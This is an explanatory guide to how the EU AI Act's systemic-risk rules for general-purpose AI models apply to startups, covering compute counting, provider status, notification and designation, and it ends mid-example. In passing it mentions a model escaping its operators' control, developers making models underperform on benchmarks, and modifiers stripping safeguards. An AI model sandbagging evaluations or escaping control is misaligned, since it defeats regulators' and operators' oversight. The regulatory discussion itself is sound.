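# How the EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI models apply to startups

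## What does the EU AI Act require of companies that make general-purpose AI models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until 2028. Most of them cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the duties depend largely on what the product is for. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) on which many such products run, and its duties depend on what the model can do. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and the French company Mistral's models as examples of GPAI models.

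Chapter V has two tiers of obligations. Every provider of a GPAI model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic).

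Classification depends on the model, not the company, so a firm with thirty employees that trains a model above the threshold has the same duties as Google. Neither tier has an exemption for small firms or startups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from spring 2025, puts the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. That cost keeps most startups below the threshold, but one that has raised several hundred million can spend that much on a model.

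### Models and providers

The legal definition describes a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because this definition is open to interpretation, the Commission published non-binding guidelines (the Guidelines) in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, a developer typically needs about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on a large dataset. A model may still be too narrow to qualify despite exceeding the threshold, or general enough to qualify without reaching it. The threshold is only a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, and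 a startup that trains its own language model from scratch will probably exceed it.

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model, so a Californian company that gives its model away to European users as part of its business is a provider. "Placing on the market" covers downloads, cloud services, access through an API and the company's own app. Internal use can also count if the company needs it to deliver a service to others or if it affects people's rights. A company that runs a systemic-risk model in its own systems cannot avoid the rules by arguing that the use is purely internal.

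Most startups build on another company's model, and using that model in a product does not by itself make them its provider. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, rarely does either. The Commission interprets the Act as making the startup a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Even then, the startup's ordinary documentation duties cover only the modification.

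Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the article excludes military uses, models that serve only scientific research, and research and testing before release, but has no exclusion for small companies. Even with the exclusion for work before release, providers have some duties well before launch. A provider that intends to sell a model has to record how it trained and tested it, and at the upper tier it also has to assess risks that arise during development.

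### The two tiers of duties

Article 53 contains the duties of every provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, lists four:

- Keep technical documentation up to date, covering the model's design, its training and testing, and the results of its evaluation. The provider hands it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of GPAI models, or to national authorities. It includes the computing resources and the energy used.
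- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The provider has to offer this without waiting for a request, though it may protect trade secrets.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must detect and respect the opt-outs by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
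- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before it releases the model.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. A systemic risk, as defined on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a model that acts autonomously and escapes its operators' control.

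Providers of such models must notify the Commission. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. They also need adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

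Moving from the Article 53 tier to the Article 55 tier is hard for a small company. A careful engineer and a lawyer can produce most of what Article 53 requires, since a competent developer already has most of the information. Article 55 requires the company to maintain a security operation, staff who can test a model for dangerous abilities, and a process that continues after launch.

Providers at either tier can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drew up in 2025, or by "alternative adequate means" that they have to justify to the Commission. The law also presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised European standard. Following the Code does not create this presumption. No such standard exists for GPAI models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one,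 according to the European Parliament.

### Free and open-source models

Startups often publish their models for anyone to download, which can exempt them from some of the Act's requirements. Under Article 53(2), a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare documentation for the authorities or for companies building on the model. A non-EU provider of such a model also need not appoint a representative. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission interprets the rules as also requiring that the release not be monetised, so making the weights downloadable is not enough to qualify. Every provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

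The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. A startup with such a model must provide the full documentation required by Article 53 and meet every obligation in Article 55. According to recital 112 of the Act, the exemption ends there because a provider may find it harder to put the necessary safeguards in place once a model is openly released. Anyone can copy published weights and remove the protections. The Commission concludes that the provider may have to assess and mitigate risks before release. Crossing the threshold therefore changes more for a company whose business relies on open publication than for one that sells access to a closed model, which never had the exemption.

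### Where the size of the company matters

Chapter V takes a company's size into account indirectly, through Recital 109. Under the version published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, duties should be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider". People who develop models non-professionally or for scientific research would be exempt, but this does not help a startup with a product to sell. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including startups, should have simplified ways of complying without excessive cost. But a recital only explains a law's purpose, so it can guide a court or an official in interpreting Article 53 but cannot remove a duty that the article imposes.

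Article 56(5) is binding, but it concerns codes of practice. In the wording that activemind.legal reproduces, performance indicators and reporting commitments in a code "shall reflect differences in size and capacity between various participants". This also applies to models with systemic risk. It affects how much a small signatory has to measure and report, but does not change the underlying duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Another part of the article requires the measures in a code to be proportionate to the risks, which favours stricter measures when a small company has a very capable model.

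Since July 2026 the Act has also contained definitions of two classes of smaller company, which it takes from Commission recommendations:

| Class | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME (Recommendation 2003/361/EC) | fewer than 250 | at most €50 million | at most €43 million |
| Small mid-cap, or SMC (Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099) | fewer than 750, and not an SME | at most €150 million | at most €129 million |

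To qualify as an SME, a company has to stay under the staff limit but needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. This matters for AI startups, which often hold a lot of investors' money long before they sell much. A laboratory with 200 employees, a billion euros in the bank and €20 million in sales is still an SME. The size classes therefore include companies that can afford to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. A company under another firm's control has to add that firm's figures to its own, so a subsidiary of a large group does not qualify. None of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 depends on a company's size class.

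### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. In the first year, the AI Office offered to work with providers and promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but a startup that releases its first model today gets no transition period.

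These dates survived a revision that postponed much of the rest of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems: from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They gave GPAI models no such delay, although standards for these are missing too. (The name causes some confusion. The Commission proposed a wider "Digital Omnibus" package in November 2025, and its changes to data protection and other digital laws were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending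 the AI Act* appeared.)

The European Union amended only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Previously the Commission could approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. Now it assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the European Artificial Intelligence Board's view, and publishes the result. The recitals give the codes' limited legal effect as the reason for the change, and confirm that providers may rely on a code the Commission has found adequate. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, which no longer matches Article 56(6). The 10^25 threshold, the two lists of duties and the open-source exemption did not change.

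The Omnibus did bring relief for small firms, but mostly for AI systems. The simplified form of technical documentation applies to Annex IV, the file for a high-risk system. The documentation of a GPAI model follows Annexes XI and XII, which have no short form under the Omnibus. The lighter rules on quality management also concern high-risk systems. Law firms' summaries can make the relief seem broader. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that more companies will be able to use simplified compliance tools, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists simplified technical documentation among the privileges that SMCs now share with SMEs. SMEs and SMCs will also have priority if the AI Office opens a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing products before launch. A startup that builds a chatbot on its own model could use the sandbox only for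 the chatbot.

A few amendments outside Chapter V affect companies that make models. Providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias in a model, under strict safeguards. Article 25(4), as amended, lists suppliers of AI models among the third parties that must agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information and technical access it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are GPAI models, so a startup that publishes its model openly may still have this duty once the high-risk rules apply. Companies with a generative product on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking its output as AI-generated.

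## How is training compute counted against the 10^25 threshold?

Under Article 51(1) of the Act, a model has systemic risk if (a) it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or (b) the Commission decides, using criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this presumption, but the Article 55 duties apply in the meantime.

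The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so the standard moves as the best models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore rule out a fixed level of capability. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, under Article 51(3). The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way, but for now compute is the only figure a startup can check itself against. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gives work on systemic-risk criteria a low priority.

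Compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the Commission calls it imperfect. Its main advantage is that a company can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test. It also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined the measure for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, though its conclusions do not bind the Commission. It cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs produced better predictions of text. Outsiders can check compute from records of hardware use without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold mostly affects developers with large budgets.

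The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold in euros would measure much the same thing, but it is unclear whether salaries and experiments should count towards it. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on them.

The link between compute and capability is weakest in the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold captures increasingly capable models.

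### What goes into the total

Recital 111 of the Act explains "cumulative" as covering the activities and methods meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For the usual stages of development this means:

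- Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data, counts in full, and so does fine-tuning. Any compute that directly changes the model's parameters counts.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, has no entry of its own in the Guidelines' annex. The changes to the parameters clearly count. Generating the attempts very probably counts too, since the model improves by training on them.
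- Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. The compute for generating it counts unless the data is publicly accessible. A startup that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.
- Parameters taken from existing models bring their compute with them. A startup that merges several models, or starts training from another model's parameters, adds the compute that went into those.

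A provider can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, which test the model without improving it
- research that helped only by teaching the staff something, including failed experiments whose results they discarded
- training the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from another model's output
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
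- repeating calculations during training to save memory.

A startup's compute total can depend heavily on how it counts reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, several hundred times less. They would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that program. Language models do not search for answers in the same way, but a developer that lets a model make many long attempts at each problem can also use more compute generating the attempts than updating the model.

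The Commission is stricter on synthetic data than Erben and colleagues, who would leave out any data that could also train other models. They compare such data to an ordinary dataset and note that nobody can easily audit a dataset to find out which model generated it. They concede that recital 111 supports counting it. The Commission followed the recital and exempted only public data, reasoning that developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Two startups that train in the same way can therefore have different compute totals if only one publishes its synthetic data.

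Erben and colleagues and the European Commission also differ on how to count compute for reused parameters. If ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are combined into one, the Commission includes the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, because combining models adds little capability for the compute involved.

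For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. A startup checking whether its model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the rule of thumb for a GPAI model, can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, but has to include it for the 10^25 threshold.

The count also continues after release. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider markets them under different names. The Guidelines tell providers whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. A startup that releases a model at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and spends a year improving it could therefore cross the threshold without starting a new model. It is unclear how this fits with the words "prior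 to deployment" in recital 111.

### Two ways to estimate compute

Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission describes two common approaches, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

For many large language models, the architecture-based estimate is simple:

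compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. As Erben and colleagues explain, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula leaves out some of the work of handling long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation.

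A hypothetical startup that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would estimate its training compute at 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the threshold.

The Commission offers the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for each token. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of theirs, and Erben and colleagues would count only these active parameters. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, whereas counting all of them gives 3.6 × 10^25, above it. The smaller figure is right because it reflects the operations the chips actually perform.

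The hardware-based estimate uses the chips:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. If the startup trains a model on 2,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), the training uses 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the startup calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses different types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their speeds.

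The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a startup must use the peak speed for the format it trained in. If it trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed from the chip's data sheet, it would report only about half its compute.

The two results for the invented startup differ by about 1%. Real estimates often differ more. In the 23 pairs that Erben and colleagues compared, the average gap was a factor of about 1.4. The Commission accepts either estimate, but Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If a regulator wanted only one, Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware-based estimate, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

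A startup may need both the hardware-based and architecture-based methods. Its cloud bill shows how many chips it used and for how long, but not how much of that time went to evaluations or abandoned experiments, which it may exclude from the count. The architecture-based method lets it calculate the compute for each stage separately if it knows how many tokens the model processed. It cannot easily use either method for synthetic data bought through a closed model's API, because it doesn't know the model's hardware use or parameter count.

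### How later training takes the startup over the line

After pre-training, the startup has 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP left before it reaches the threshold. Suppose it now uses its model to generate 12 trillion tokens of synthetic text and trains on the best 2 trillion. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 6 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on 1.5 trillion of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six.

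| Stage | Calculation | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.30 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × 70 billion × 12 trillion | 1.68 |
| Training on the part it keeps | 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 0.84 |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 2 × 70 billion × 6 trillion | 0.84 |
| Learning from the attempts | 6 × 70 billion × 1.5 trillion | 0.63 |
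| Total | | 10.29 |

The later stages add about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. With the hardware-based figure for pre-training, the total is 1.02 × 10^25.

The startup crosses the threshold only because discarded samples count. It used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the 10 trillion tokens it discarded, and without them its total would be 8.9 × 10^24. If it published all of its synthetic text, it could exclude all the compute used to generate that text, which would bring the total to 8.6 × 10^24, and the model would be no less capable in either case.

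The Commission's 30% margin applies to the accuracy of a compute estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A startup whose best estimate is 1.03 × 10^25 therefore cannot subtract 30% and report a lower number. The margin is mainly a reason for caution just below the threshold, because the true figure could exceed 10^25 whenever the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 meets the Commission's standard even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

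The European Commission also expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before a large pre-training run begins, and the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start once they know that the model will exceed the threshold. The startup's estimate would have to include compute for the synthetic data and reinforcement learning it had already planned. If it decided on them only after seeing the pre-trained model, it would have to update its estimate then.

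### What a run of this size costs

The Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros comes from a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, arrived at a lower figure the same year. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he assumed that a company would train on Nvidia's H100 chips in an 8-bit format, at 40% utilisation, and pay $2 an hour per chip. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.94 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $10.4 million.

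Part of the gap probably comes from the number format. The same chips run at about half the speed in a 16-bit format, so Clark's method then gives about $14 million, or $21 million with the allowance for failures. The estimates may also cover different things, since Clark priced only chip rental, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

Computing power has become cheaper since then. Erben and colleagues also put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, based on a 2024 source, and cite a long-run trend in which compute becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year. Two years of that trend would lower the cost to about $3.8 million in 2026, or $5.7 million with Clark's allowance for failures. This is an extrapolation, and high demand for AI chips may have kept rental prices from following the trend. The computing bill today is plausibly between roughly $4 million and $20 million, depending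 mostly on the chip format and how much goes wrong.

A startup does not need several hundred million euros to train a model above the threshold, although hiring the people who can do it may cost far more than the computing. Clark expected the threshold to cover more companies than legislators had anticipated.

### When a startup modifies another company's model

The Act contains no test for when a startup that modifies another company's model becomes its provider. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

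Suppose a startup takes an open model with 100 billion parameters, which its developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and trains it further on 2 trillion tokens of legal text. The further training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the original compute. The startup does not become the model's provider, because the limit is 10^25 FLOP, which it would reach only after almost 17 trillion tokens.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a startup cannot be expected to know the figure and has no way to estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit, which depends on the original model:

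| Original model | Limit if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

If the original model were above the 10^25 threshold, the startup training on legal text would still be safe, because it could train on about 5.6 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. For models below the threshold, the replacement limit can be much stricter than a third of the original compute. If another company modified the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example after pre-training, a third of the original compute would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company didn't know the original compute, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, over 60 times lower, and it would reach that limit after about 80 billion tokens. It is therefore worth looking for the number of parameters and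 training tokens, which are enough to estimate the original compute with the architecture-based formula.

The consequences of crossing the limit depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, the startup's duties usually cover only its own changes and the data it added. If it does, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the startup has to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

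Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them its parameters, which can make it unclear whether the customer or the original provider is the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the parameters may be an important factor.

The one-third rule can produce odd results when the original model is just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a startup adds 3 × 10^24 more, which is over a third of the original, so the startup becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the compute behind reused parameters counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk appears to apply even though neither company used that much compute on its own. If the startup adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still above 10^25, but the modification is less than a third of the original, so the startup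 does not normally become a provider. Since the original company's model remains below the threshold, on a literal reading nobody has Article 55 duties for the modified model. The Commission could still treat the startup as a provider, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly.

A more general objection is that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model on post-training, the training that follows pre-training, and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. That was a quarter of the compute used for pre-training, so another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed below the one-third limit, even though the work turned an ordinary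 language model into one that could reason through hard problems. A modifier could also remove a model's safeguards with far less compute.

The Commission defends its compute limit partly on practical grounds. Companies can check it fairly easily, and the Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It set the limit at a third of the original model's training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, companies that modify large models would reach it after much less training than those that modify small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the limit. The rule is mainly meant for a future in which companies use more compute for modifications, and the Commission says it may change its approach as the technology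 develops.

*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, explores a more direct test that compares a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after the modification. Compute and data serve as proxies for these measurements. The test would catch a small modification with a large effect, but a startup would have to test both models to find out whether it had any duties. It can check the one-third rule with a few multiplications.

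### Distillation and models withheld from the EU

In distillation, a startup trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. The European Commission confirms that the startup does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. The startup must count the compute used to generate the output if the data is not public. Suppose a startup trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion generated by a model with 200 billion active parameters. Training takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the data takes 4 × 10^23. The total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^25 threshold, even if the stronger model took 10^26 FLOP to train. The startup is the provider of its own model but has no Article 55 duties unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

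The rules are less clear when a provider distills its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller variants of a GPAI model remain GPAI models if the larger version met the test. If the same reasoning applies to systemic risk, a startup with a model above 10^25 FLOP could not avoid the systemic-risk tier by releasing only a small distilled version. But the counting rules suggest the opposite, because they exclude the compute used to train the original model even when it is the provider's own.

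A startup can also become the provider of a model above the threshold without training anything. If a startup obtains a model elsewhere and sells a product containing it in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market. The original developer is normally the model's provider. However, if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, the startup becomes the provider instead.

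For example, a startup in Lisbon might build a customer-service tool on an American model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, whose licence prohibits use in the EU. The one-third rule would not protect the startup, because its responsibility comes from bringing the model to the EU market, not from modifying it. It would have the duties of both tiers for a model at five times the threshold, and would need technical documentation on training it had no part in.

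## When must a startup notify the AI Office, and when can the Commission designate a model?

Companies calculate their own training compute, so the Commission normally learns of a model above 10^25 FLOP from its provider. Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to report the model. It also lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, even if the model is below the threshold.

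### What triggers the duty to notify

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is that it has high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this would oblige a startup to notify whenever its model matched the best ones, however little compute it had used. The European Commission applies the duty more narrowly. Until it adopts a delegated act with other indicators, it recognises only two triggers:

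- The model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or will do so.
- The startup modifies a model that has high-impact capabilities and uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The European Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety and security duties, unless it has designated their model. A startup with a smaller model therefore does not have to keep comparing it with the latest releases from the largest laboratories.

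The provider must notify "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start before training ends. According to Recital 112, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, a provider can know early whether the model will meet the requirement because large training runs take considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. The recital adds that early notice helps the AI Office prepare for the model's release and lets the provider start talking to the Office, which is especially important for models that the provider plans to publish openly.

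In its Guidelines, the European Commission wants providers to notify if, from their estimate before pre-training, they can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. That is a lower standard than the Act's own wording, which requires notice once the provider knows the model will reach it. The Commission bases its enforcement on the Guidelines, so a startup gains little by waiting for certainty.

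### What the notification contains and how to send it

Under the Act, the notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission takes this to mean the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. The startup in Lisbon that became the provider of someone else's model would have to rely on such approximations because it has no records of the training.

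The notification is a short document that the engineer who estimated the compute could probably write in a day. A provider can also attach arguments that its model has no systemic risk, but preparing them takes much more work.

Providers send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full Guidelines. A provider outside the EU can do this through its authorised representative. Older instructions may be out of date. Sorbonne Université's 2025 copy of the page, for example, tells providers to contact the AI Office by e-mail.

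A startup probably does not need to notify the AI Office again for each new version of a model, since the Commission counts all the startup's versions from one pre-training run as the same model.

### A timeline for a planned run

Suppose a startup in Tallinn plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 100 days, and the startup plans to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for later training.

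| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The startup settles the design, reserves the chips and estimates a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks begin. |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 5 April | Pre-training starts |
| 27 June | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities takes effect |
| 14 July | Pre-training ends |
| October | The startup releases the model |

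If the startup counted the two weeks from when its compute passed the threshold, it would put the deadline at 11 July, almost four months too late. The deadline depends on when the startup knew that the model would exceed the threshold, so it should keep dated copies of its estimates.

Timing is harder for a startup that changes its plans. The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section needed only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. If its developer had planned nothing more by 1 March, it would have nothing to report. If it then decided on 3 May to add the synthetic data and reinforcement learning that bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have until 17 May to notify. To two significant figures, the total is 1.0 × 10^25, which looks exactly at the threshold, so it would be sensible to give the unrounded figure in the description as well.

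### Designation of models below the threshold

The Commission's power to designate a model under Article 51(1)(b) provides for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. To decide whether such a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most capable models, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page and artificialintelligenceact.eu give them as:

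- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of the training
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text or images, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type, and special kinds of data such as biological sequences
- (e) the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
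- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it
- (g) the number of registered end users.

The Annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. The Commission may change the criteria through a delegated act.

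A small company can reach 10,000 business users. If each paid €20 a month, the startup would earn only €2.4 million a year. But the presumption in criterion (f) concerns only the model's reach. Passing 10,000 users does not put the model in the systemic-risk tier or oblige the startup to notify anyone.

The Act is less clear on whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. It defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that a popular model with modest capabilities should stay outside the tier. But Article 51(1)(b), as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and those words would add little if the model always needed the capabilities too. The overall assessment in recital 111 makes designation more likely when a model has both wide reach and strong capabilities.

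The Commission has sought outside advice on these questions. The Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of experts, whose work between September 2024 and June 2025 informed the Guidelines. In October 2025 the Centre published six external studies, including one on reach as a criterion for systemic risk, one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The last question also matters for designation because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. It cannot designate a narrow translation model under Article 52, even if the model has 50,000 business users.

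### How a small model could qualify

The previous section described a startup that distilled a 30-billion-parameter model from a stronger one, using 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. The startup has no duty to notify. Suppose the model can work on software for a day without help, finds security flaws almost as well as the leading models, and has 12,000 European companies as registered users.

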